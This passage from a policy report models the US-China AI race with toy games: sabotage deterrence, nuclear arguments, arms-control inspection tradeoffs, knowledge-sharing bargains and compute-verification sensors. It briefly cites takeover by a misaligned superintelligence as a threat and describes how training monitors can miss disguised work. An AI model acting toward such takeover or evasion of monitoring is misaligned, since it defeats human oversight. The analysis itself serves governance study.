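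3. The laggard decides whether to sabotage the leader's project.
4. The leader decides whether to retaliate.

Some invented numbers show what the threat requires. Suppose the leader gains 10 if its bid succeeds, loses 5 if the laggard wrecks it, and gets 0 by holding back. Let v be the chance that the laggard notices the bid in time, and w the chance that its sabotage works. If the laggard always acts on what it sees, the leader holds back only if

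vw > 10/(10 + 5),

or about 67 per cent. A laggard with an 80 per cent chance of noticing and an 80 per cent chance of success stops only 64 per cent of bids, so the leader goes ahead. Raising the chance of noticing to 90 per cent brings the total to 72 per cent, which is enough to deter the leader.

The laggard must also be willing to act. Suppose it would lose 10 if a bid succeeded and expects to lose 2 from retaliation. If q is the probability it gives to a suspicious project being a real bid, sabotage is worthwhile when 10qw > 2. With w at 80 per cent, this holds whenever q is above 25 per cent, so the laggard would attack some projects that it thinks are probably harmless.

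These mistakes weaken deterrence, because the leader gains less by holding back if it may suffer sabotage anyway. If a leader that holds back still has a 20 per cent chance of losing its project to a mistaken attack, the laggard has to stop 73 per cent of real bids, and 72 per cent is no longer enough. So the laggard has to convince the leader that it will sabotage a bid for superintelligence and that it will leave the leader alone if it holds back.

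### Would the threat work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks that the laggard's intelligence about its rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. In the game, waiting for better evidence raises q but lowers v, because the leader may reach superintelligence before the attack and could then prevent it.

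Hendrycks and colleagues propose to improve visibility through espionage and inspections, which AI systems could carry out without exposing a project's secrets. Inspections would help prevent mistaken attacks as well as missed bids, since a leader that was holding back could show it. But a leader that meant to break out could refuse inspection, and the laggard would then have to decide whether the refusal was enough reason to attack.

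Mazarr objects that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a missile campaign but weaker against MAIM as a whole, which relies first on sabotage and hacking. A saboteur may need to disrupt only the one project that is about to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who regard deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, warn that AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stops working. A laggard would then have only missiles to threaten with, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

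In the game, if the expected cost of retaliation rises from 2 to 6, a laggard whose attack has an 80 per cent chance of success has to be 75 per cent sure before it acts. If the cost rises to 9, it would not act even if it were certain, because the attack would save it only 8 on average. The leader can work this out, so it would no longer take the threat seriously.

Mazarr thinks the worst problem is escalation. He says each side would watch the other obsessively for a moment of danger that nobody can define, and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the powers should agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that neither mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a wider war. They also propose building data centres far from cities. These measures would make an attack less deadly and easier to interpret, but would not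 help the laggard work out whether the project it was watching was a bid for superintelligence.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also flawed. Mazarr argues that peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise describes an AGI race as having no credible second strike, so a laggard's threat has to work before the leader deploys.

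The two sides disagree most directly about whether a leader should protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable. They argue that burying a huge data centre would be very slow and expensive, and would still leave it open to sabotage from inside. Mazarr wants both countries to disperse, hide and harden their AI systems, and to promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, because it would help whatever course the race took.

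In the game, protection against sabotage reduces mistaken attacks but also weakens deterrence. If it cuts sabotage's chance of success from 80 to 30 per cent, the laggard must be 67 per cent sure that the leader is making a bid for superintelligence before it attacks, rather than 25 per cent, so it makes fewer mistakes. But even if the laggard has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a real bid, it now stops only 27 per cent of such bids, and the leader goes ahead. Protection is therefore better than vulnerability only if mistaken attacks are a greater danger than an unchecked superintelligence.

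Mazarr thinks the danger of a sudden breakthrough is small. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when a state could seize control. The bargaining model partly supports him, since a shift in eight steps caused no war. But a step is a problem if it is too big for the leader to compensate for in time. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence of acceleration but are far from showing that a small lead will become unbeatable.

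There is stronger historical evidence that sabotage is possible than that the threat of it deters anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case the target had gone ahead with its programme, so the attackers had to carry out the sabotage, and North Korea still went on to build nuclear weapons. None of the targets was a great power with a large nuclear arsenal.

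### When sabotage pays whatever the rival does

In MAIM, sabotage is a punishment for making a bid, but Root models it as a way to compete. The RAND paper begins with the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

If Root is right about these payoffs, MAIM cannot work, because a leader that will be sabotaged either way gains nothing by holding back. In the game above, a bid would then bring the leader the same losses as restraint if sabotage succeeds, and a gain of 10 if it fails. The threat deters only if the laggard would rather leave a restrained leader alone, and the leader's economic growth may be reason enough for the laggard to attack.

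Root then adds complications one at a time, first "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, then repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes competition more intense and the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems with goals their makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous capabilities. In that version, the two countries could share an interest in nonproliferation.

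The following payoffs are invented, but they show how these forces pull against each other:

| Payoff to a state when | Without wonder weapons | With wonder weapons |
|---|---|---|
| it sabotages alone | 4 | 6 |
| both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| both sabotage | 1 | 1 |
| it cooperates alone | 0 | −2 |

The wonder weapons raise both greed and fear from 1 to 3. Suppose that both states also face an expected loss from disaster unless both cooperate. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium once that loss reaches 1 without wonder weapons, or 3 with them. A more powerful technology therefore makes cooperation easier only if it raises the expected loss from disaster faster than the rewards of attack. The argument over *The Manhattan Trap* depended on the same comparison.

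Root's result on repetition is surprising because repetition could sustain restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. In that model, both countries can always punish cheating later, but sabotage may take that ability away. A victim that has lost its data centres, or faces a wonder weapon, may be too weak to retaliate, and a rival that expects this has more reason to attack early.

### Nuclear weapons in a world with AGI

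The laggard's motive to attack depends on how badly it would fare once the leader had AGI. Fearon, who wrote the 1995 paper on war, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a laggard with nuclear weapons would fare better than many people suppose. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its weapons.

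AGI could change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or decide where its weapons go by flipping coins, which even a very intelligent AI couldn't predict without the necessary information.

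A perfect defence would face similar countermeasures. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory or release underwater drones near enemy ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop.

Fearon argues that even a leader with AGI could not safely invade the laggard, so in the bargaining model the laggard's prospects, p′, fall less than it might fear. A nuclear war would also put the cost of war, k, far above 0.5, and as shown earlier, no shift in power could justify an attack once k was above that level. Fearon therefore sees little reason for a frantic arms race or pre-emptive attacks.

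This argument against expecting conquest is convincing, but the case for MAIM also rests on other threats. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security. IAPS lists a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence as a separate reason to stop a rival's project, and a nuclear arsenal would not obviously protect against that. A laggard that fears an accident more than an invasion could accept Fearon's argument and still want to sabotage the leader.

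Fearon also concedes that AGI could help a state win limited conflicts, for example by improving China's ability to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The risk of nuclear escalation makes it dangerous to bomb a leader's data centres, just as it makes it dangerous to invade a laggard. If he is right, the most violent threats in MAIM are both less necessary and less credible.

### What leaders believe

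The political scientist Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, starts from what leaders believe about AGI. Though not a direct reply to Fearon, his chapter shows a limit of Fearon's argument. A state that wrongly believes its rival is about to become invincible has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Fearon's own evidence could add to this fear. If nobody can test a disarming first strike, the lagging state can't rule out that one would work, even though the leading state can't be sure of it.

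A small amount of doubt can be enough to prompt an attack. In the bargaining example with k = 0.1, suppose A is unsure whether B's AGI will leave A's chance of winning at 60 per cent or cut it to 20 per cent. A attacks if it thinks the probability of the cut is more than about 14 per cent. If k is above 0.5, A does not attack even if it is certain of the cut. Mistaken beliefs are therefore most dangerous when leaders think they would lose little by attacking.

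That fits Mueller's conclusion that major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are obvious, and that small or covert attacks are harder to deter. A state can't retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked it. Even if it knows, destroying an equal amount of the attacker's AI may be too weak a punishment, because a state that is losing the race may gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to cripple the leader's. But covert attacks tend to do less damage, which makes them less appealing. The remaining danger is that a small attack is discovered and escalates into a war.

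Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, but that mutual fear during an intense crisis could be dangerous. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give that fear.

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance, and notes that they can conflict. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may calm a rival, but it may also make the rival better at attacking. Measures with few such drawbacks include getting better at tracing cyberattacks and building spare capacity that lets an AI industry survive an attack.

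Perhaps neither government wants to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. Sabotage would then destroy what China hoped to copy. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and that American officials expect to stay ahead. On that account, neither side yet expects the sudden shift that would make an attack worthwhile.

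CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank report published in August, urges Washington to hold an exercise on how and when it could block a Chinese AGI project. The news site Futurism covered the report under a headline about considering military strikes on Chinese data centres (Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The recommendation is for an exercise, however, and the report also advises creating diplomatic channels with China and warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor observable. A Chinese official who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the United States was planning an attack.

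Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, since this may frighten a rival into acting. But the US government has limited influence over what people believe about AGI. AI companies have much more, and they attract investment by promising that the technology will be transformative.

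## Agreements that rivals must enforce themselves

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a treaty. An agreement between them to limit AI would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that it would last only while each country preferred keeping it to breaking it at every stage. The repeated RAND game has such an agreement, in which the threat of a permanent race restrains both countries, but each country in the game can see what the other has done. In practice, a government may have to admit inspectors before its rival can see that much, and the inspectors may learn more than they need to check compliance.

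### When inspection is dangerous

Arming is expensive, so two rivals should be able to save money by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would produce. Such agreements are rare, partly because each side fears that the other will cheat in secret. A state can prove that it is complying by opening its territory, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to do this because it also shows a rival where they are weak.

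In one model, state B may arm and state A watches for it. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and in return A gives it a larger share of whatever they are disputing. If B cheats, A finds out with probability τ in each period. The deal must be transparent enough to deter B from cheating, and secure enough that A would not use what it learns to attack.

Some invented numbers show how these requirements can collide. The states share something worth 1 in every period, and a payoff next period counts for 90 per cent of one today, so the total is worth 10. Without a deal A attacks, which leaves A with 6 and B with 2 and destroys the rest. Arming costs B 0.1 per period and has a 20 per cent chance of success, after which B's position is worth 7. Compared with being caught, one period of cheating therefore brings B an expected gain of

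0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 2) − 0.1 = 0.8.

Against this, B risks its reward for complying. The reward can be worth at most 2, the amount that war would destroy, because A would rather fight than offer more. B loses it if A detects the cheating, or if the arming succeeds and so becomes obvious. B complies if

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2 ≥ 0.8,

which means that τ must be at least 31 per cent. Monitoring can miss two violations out of three in any period and still be good enough. But if B had a 40 per cent chance of arming successfully in each period, τ would have to be 91 per cent.

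Now suppose that A's spies alone detect cheating 10 per cent of the time, so B has to admit inspectors. What they learn improves A's prospects in a war by x and worsens B's by the same amount. A could attack next period, which is worth 0.9 × (6 + x) today. B could throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which is worth 2.6. Both states will keep the deal only if these alternatives, plus the 1 they divide in the current period, come to no more than the total:

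1 + 0.9 × (6 + x) + 2.6 ≤ 10.

So x can be no more than about 1.1. How much detection that allows depends on how much A learns along the way:

| Rise in x for each extra 10 points of detection | Lowest detection that deters B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | yes |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% | yes |
| 0.3 | 43% | 47% | barely |
| 0.4 | 51% | 38% | no |

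The lower limit rises because a stronger A has a better alternative to the deal and will offer B less for complying. The range is empty in the bottom row. A deal would spare both states the damage of a war, but any inspections good enough to reassure A would tempt it to attack.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have tracked this. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were.

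Better technology can make more agreements possible. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but signed a similar agreement, SALT I, after satellites had made spying more reliable. Satellites could not follow the mobile missiles covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, so American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. They then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves and settled on a narrower scheme, with a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

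Iraq is the most troubling case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. He had reason to obstruct them because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt. In the model, A knows exactly how much openness would harm B, so A would not make this mistake. Real negotiations can therefore go worse than the model predicts.

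According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The tradeoff therefore arises in important cases, but it didn't necessarily cause all of that arming, and earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics.

### Trading restraint for knowledge

A leader can also offer a laggard benefits, such as knowledge, in exchange for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear technology, much of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

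In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in AI, and at some unknown point the next discovery turns out to be a breakthrough that transforms the balance of power. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both race until the breakthrough.

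Stafford and Trager give an example with these values:

- Research costs a state 1 per period and produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time.
- A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it.
- Each discovery that advances the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, which brings the winner 1 per period for ever and costs the loser 4.
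- Each state that does research causes accidents, which cost both states 0.25 per period on average.
- A payoff next period counts for 95 per cent of one today.

We can use these values to work out what each state expects. The laggard compares the bargain with a race. The leader has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share an older one or keep everything and start a race.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard keeps the bargain | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader keeps everything |
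|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

The bargain holds only when the gap is 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard won't give up, because its chance of overtaking the leader is too good. At 3 or more, the leader is so far ahead that it no longer needs to offer the laggard anything. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

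High stakes make the bargain easier to sustain in this model, whereas in the RAND model a larger winner's advantage made racing more tempting. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard accepts the bargain at any gap, but the leader always refuses it because being overtaken would hurt less. Even when it is only one discovery ahead, the leader gets 27.9 by keeping everything and 26.8 by sharing.

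The value of ordinary discoveries matters too. If it is low, a laggard far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any payment. If it is very high, no gap between the two states can sustain the bargain, because both gain too much from breaking it. The Goldilocks effect appears at intermediate values.

Paying the laggard in cash would be simpler than sharing knowledge, but a laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before then, so the leader may never offer the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement. Stafford and Trager also find cases where cash works and sharing knowledge does not.

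They also find that the bargain can survive when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This works, for example, when the breakthrough is probably far off, or when accidents are so likely or damaging that secret research isn't worth the risk. The bargain can also survive when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, if the leader shares on a fixed schedule. Both results hold only for some parameter values.

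The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the idea that countries are more likely to accept limits when they get something in return. In the first draft, the United States and the Soviet Union asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons and offered them little in exchange. Several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade, and they insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, which the superpowers then added. But some studies have found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Alliances also persuaded many countries to do without them.

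An AI version would be harder to keep. In the model, every discovery the leader shares brings the laggard a step closer to the breakthrough, and only the laggard's promise keeps it from going further. The laggard in the table also expects to lose 2.4 even if both sides keep the bargain, mainly because the leader will win. A laggard that could sabotage the leader's project might prefer that to the bargain, but the model doesn't include this option.

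### The dead zone and the AI cartel

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. They draw on the theory in their earlier article *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which covers technologies with both civilian and military uses. Two properties of AI together make inspection nearly impossible. Its civilian and military versions look alike, so inspectors would have to examine code and training data to tell them apart. It is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so inspectors who looked that closely would see many other secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the first property means inspectors must intrude more to reach a given level of detection, and the second makes intrusion more dangerous, which puts AI in the bottom row of the first table.

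Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an "IAEA for AI" that would inspect the most general AI models. Inspectors of a leading AI model might learn a lot about a country's conventional forces, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* relies less on inspection, but the two governments would have to agree on which AI research the laggard was giving up, which is hard if the forbidden work looks like the permitted work.

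Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members would put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run those systems on separate hardware, and require them to produce reasoning that people can check. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from members. Vaynman and Volpe model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to everyone else.

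A leading state would join because visible weapons deter better than hidden ones and because it could later negotiate limits on weapons it can recognise. Companies have joined similar schemes for commercial reasons. Timber firms accept certification because certified wood sells for more. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders rely on customs checks that only governments can provide. AI companies might likewise want military contracts, a say in the rules, and government help in complying with them.

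A state would cheat by passing off a military system as a civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe expect the cartel to hold only if a cheater's advantage would be small and could not stay secret for long, and if the rules did not expose companies' secrets. They say less about why companies would cheat, but a company could save money by skipping the separate hardware, or sell unmarked systems to armies outside the cartel.

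These conditions exclude the danger that most race models study. If the first state to build AGI could disarm its rivals, the temptation to cheat would be very strong, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that cooperation would then fail. They also expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies lead the research, although companies now keep some of their strongest models in-house. A watermark can show that a system is military, but a missing watermark doesn't show that a system is civilian, so inspectors would still have to examine unmarked systems to catch a cheat, which brings back the original problem. The cartel could help keep drones and missiles recognisable, but it would not limit how fast anyone trains more capable AI.

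### What verification tools would change

An agreement to limit training would need inspectors to check computing power, which is easier to observe than software. Researchers are developing tools for this, and each changes a different parameter in Coe and Vaynman's model. Satellites would improve what A can detect on its own. Sensors in data centres would raise τ once B had opened up to monitoring, while privacy-protecting devices would lower x, the military value of what A learns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) sets the goal of making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long, even for a state spending billions of dollars on evasion.

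The best recent result is from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which used a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia chip to record the current while the chip did its declared work, either running a model or sitting idle. A program learned these patterns and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of normal use, typically within three seconds.

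This is far above the 31 per cent that B's restraint required in the example, but the test used one small model on one chip, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. The monitor is also easy to corrupt. When 18 of the 358 windows in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold contained training, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

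False alarms could be a further difficulty. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle time. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Coe and Vaynman assume there are no false alarms, and note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as they become more common, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

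Measuring how much computing a chip has done is harder than recognising what kind of computing it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it is 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions, the figure falls to 5.9 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still equal the full-time output of 5,900 chips. Rerunning the work also requires access to the operator's models and data, so it raises x as well as τ unless the operator can keep that material secret.

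Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device to reduce that exposure. It would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a short fingerprint of everything that passes through them. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints. It could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. With 3,200 such checks, the verifier would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand. Like the missile sensor, the device would let the verifier check one thing while revealing little else. However, nobody has built it yet, and although it would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, it would not stop the work itself.

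Other tools a treaty would need are also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies power monitoring and physical inspection as ready for use, but lists meters built into chips, proofs of what a chip has trained, and hardware off-switches as still in research. Inspectors could combine several imperfect methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on chips, data centres and personnel. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, together they would catch 98 per cent. But the layers may not be independent, because a state that can defeat one may be able to defeat others in the same way.

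None of these sensors helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden sites is the part of verification that would fail first. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.

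A rival can find a very large data centre without permission, just as it could find a battleship. If better methods let developers train dangerous systems on a few hundred chips, satellites would no longer be enough to check compliance. Inspectors would need access to ordinary buildings all over the country, and few governments would consider that safe.

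## Governments and firms as players with different goals

When a government signs an agreement on AI, companies have to carry it out. The private companies that train the leading American AI models answer to investors and customers as well as to the US government. Most of the toy models so far leave out the difference between a government and its companies by treating each country as a single player.

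Treating each country as a single player leaves out the difference between a government's payoffs and a company's. In the RAND example, countries face a prisoner's dilemma only if the expected harm from disaster is below 1.6. Suppose the harm to the whole country is 3, but a company and its investors would bear only 1 of it. If the other payoffs are the same, the government would hold back once it trusted its rival to do so, but the company would race regardless. Companies could therefore break a treaty that both governments wanted.

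Rivals may not distinguish between a country and its companies. Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, studied how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind released in 2016. Using over 11,000 Chinese military publications, Xiao estimates that the release caused a significant rise in papers on military AI. Chinese officers saw the program as a sign of American power, although a London laboratory had built it to play the board game Go. Other events at the time may have contributed, but the case shows how a company can alarm a rival state without any decision by the company's own government.

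### The state, firms and researchers

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, divides a country into three players. Her model covers strategic general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, could create great economic value and could substantially affect national security. Each player has fixed goals, but its resources and constraints change as the technology matures:

| | State | Firms | Researchers |
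|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | growth, military leadership, lower risk | profit | research |
| Research funding | shrinking resource | growing resource | constant constraint |
| Ability to innovate | shrinking resource | growing resource | shrinking resource |
| Laws and regulations | growing resource | growing constraint | growing constraint |
| Public concern | growing constraint | growing constraint | constant resource |

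Two players have a common interest, or "synergy", when their goals agree and one has what the other lacks. They have a conflict when their goals clash and at least one can obstruct the other. For example, a government needs the products that firms develop, so it wants those firms to thrive. But it also wants to keep the products from its enemies, while the firms want to sell them everywhere. Both the synergy and the conflict grow as the technology matures.

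Leung describes three phases. First, the state pays for risky basic research. Firms then take over once they can see a profit, and the technology spreads abroad. Finally, a few firms dominate the market, and the state tries to regain control, often after an accident or an attack. The model has no numerical payoffs, so it predicts which way a relationship will move but not how far or who will win.

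### The fight over encryption

Leung tests the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Until the 1970s the US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography research. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, invented a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, and two years later three MIT researchers developed the first implementation.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the spread of this research. It pressed for a say in research grants. One of its employees warned the organisers of a 1977 conference that the talks could break the law, and in 1978 the agency tried to use secrecy orders to classify two outside inventors' patent applications. The conference went ahead, and the NSA withdrew both orders after public protests.

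In the 1980s banks and other businesses began to want encryption, and firms took the lead in developing it. The NSA found that private companies could meet its needs more cheaply, so it worked with some of them on new products, but it also tried to limit what the industry sold abroad.

The conflict peaked in the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let law enforcement agencies obtain the keys. The administration offered looser export rules to firms that used the chip. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices, and companies sold fewer than 8,000 others.

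Export controls lasted longer. American firms could sell strong encryption at home but only much weaker versions abroad. Some, including Sun Microsystems, avoided this limit by supplying strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries. Foreign competitors also met demand that American firms could not, and an industry count found 210 products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. Many American vendors built a single product for both markets, weak enough to export, so the controls also reduced security at home. The government relaxed the controls in 1998 and much further in 2000.

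As the model predicts, the state relied more on firms and used the law against them more often. But the model doesn't explain why the state lost. That depended on how easily firms could move their work and how easily customers could buy elsewhere, and neither is among Leung's resources and constraints.

Leung's other cases also fit her model only partly. Firms that worked with the state faced a public backlash in cryptography, but not in aerospace or biotechnology. She also refined the model while studying these cases, so their fit is weaker evidence for it than a successful forecast would be.

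### What Leung predicted for AI

Her forecasts for AI are a better test. In 2019 she expected the US government to use export controls against AI firms and researchers, but with limited success on software. She also expected firms to split over whether to work with the military, and researchers to lose influence as companies funded and employed more of them.

The government has since used export controls in this way, as the events of June 2026 below show. Firms have also split over military work. In 2018, after staff protests, Google said it would not renew its work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and the defence company Anduril later began work on the project. More recently, Anthropic refused to let its products be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon ended an agreement with the company and in March 2026 declared it a supply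 chain risk, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. Leung foresaw such refusals but said less about how a state might punish them.

The forecast about researchers is harder to judge. Amazon and Microsoft kept their government contracts in 2018 despite employee protests, as Leung would expect. Staff can still organise, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did, but it is unclear how much they influenced their employers, because the chief executives had their own reasons for wanting a slowdown.

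All of this concerns the United States. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts an American model led by technology firms and venture capital with a Chinese one led by the state. A Chinese company has less freedom to refuse its government, so the same technology may lead to different politics there.

### A regulator and a firm

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) includes a firm's ability to move, which was missing from the encryption case. In its game, a government first decides whether to regulate. The firm then complies, leaves the market or evades the rule through regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to a country with weaker rules while still serving customers in the first country. The government can tolerate this or extend its rule to what the firm does abroad.

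Google Books is one example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use", and then offered the service in Europe. The CLOUD Act is an example of the government's reply. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the act in 2018 to cover American companies' data wherever they keep it.

The tree below adds invented payoffs, with the government's first and the firm's second:

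```
Government
├─ makes no rule                       0, 10
└─ makes a rule ── Firm
                   ├─ complies         4, 6
                   ├─ leaves          −3, 0
                   └─ evades ── Government
                                ├─ tolerates it    −1, 8
                                └─ extends rule     2, 3
```

We can solve the game by starting with the last decision. If the firm evades, the government gets 2 by extending the rule and −1 by tolerating the evasion, so it extends the rule. The firm can foresee this, so it expects 3 from evading, 0 from leaving and 6 from complying, and it complies. The government therefore makes the rule, which gives it 4 instead of 0, and never has to extend it.

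Now suppose that other countries would retaliate against an extended rule, lowering the government's payoff by 4. Extending the rule would then give the government −2, so it would tolerate evasion, and the firm would evade because doing so would give it 8 rather than 6. The government does better by making no rule. An outsider would see no rule and no evasion, and might wrongly conclude that the government thought the technology was safe.

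The firm may also be unsure whether the government will extend the rule. If it puts the probability at r, evasion is worth 8 − 5r to it, so it complies when r is above 40 per cent. The government can therefore get the firm to comply without being certain to extend the rule, as long as the firm thinks an extension is likely enough.

A firm does best to leave the market when complying with a rule would destroy its business and it has no hope of evading the rule. A government that foresees this will make the rule only if it would rather do without the product than have it without the rule.

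### Capture and rival governments

Regulatory capture occurs when regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. A firm that gains from evasion can share the gain with a country that agrees to keep its rules weak. In the tree, successful evasion is worth 2 more to the firm than compliance. The firm can give the host country 1 of this in jobs and taxes and keep the other 1. The first government gets −1 instead of 4, so it loses 5 while the firm and the host together gain 2. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give Ireland as an example. They say technology companies captured its privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's privacy law.

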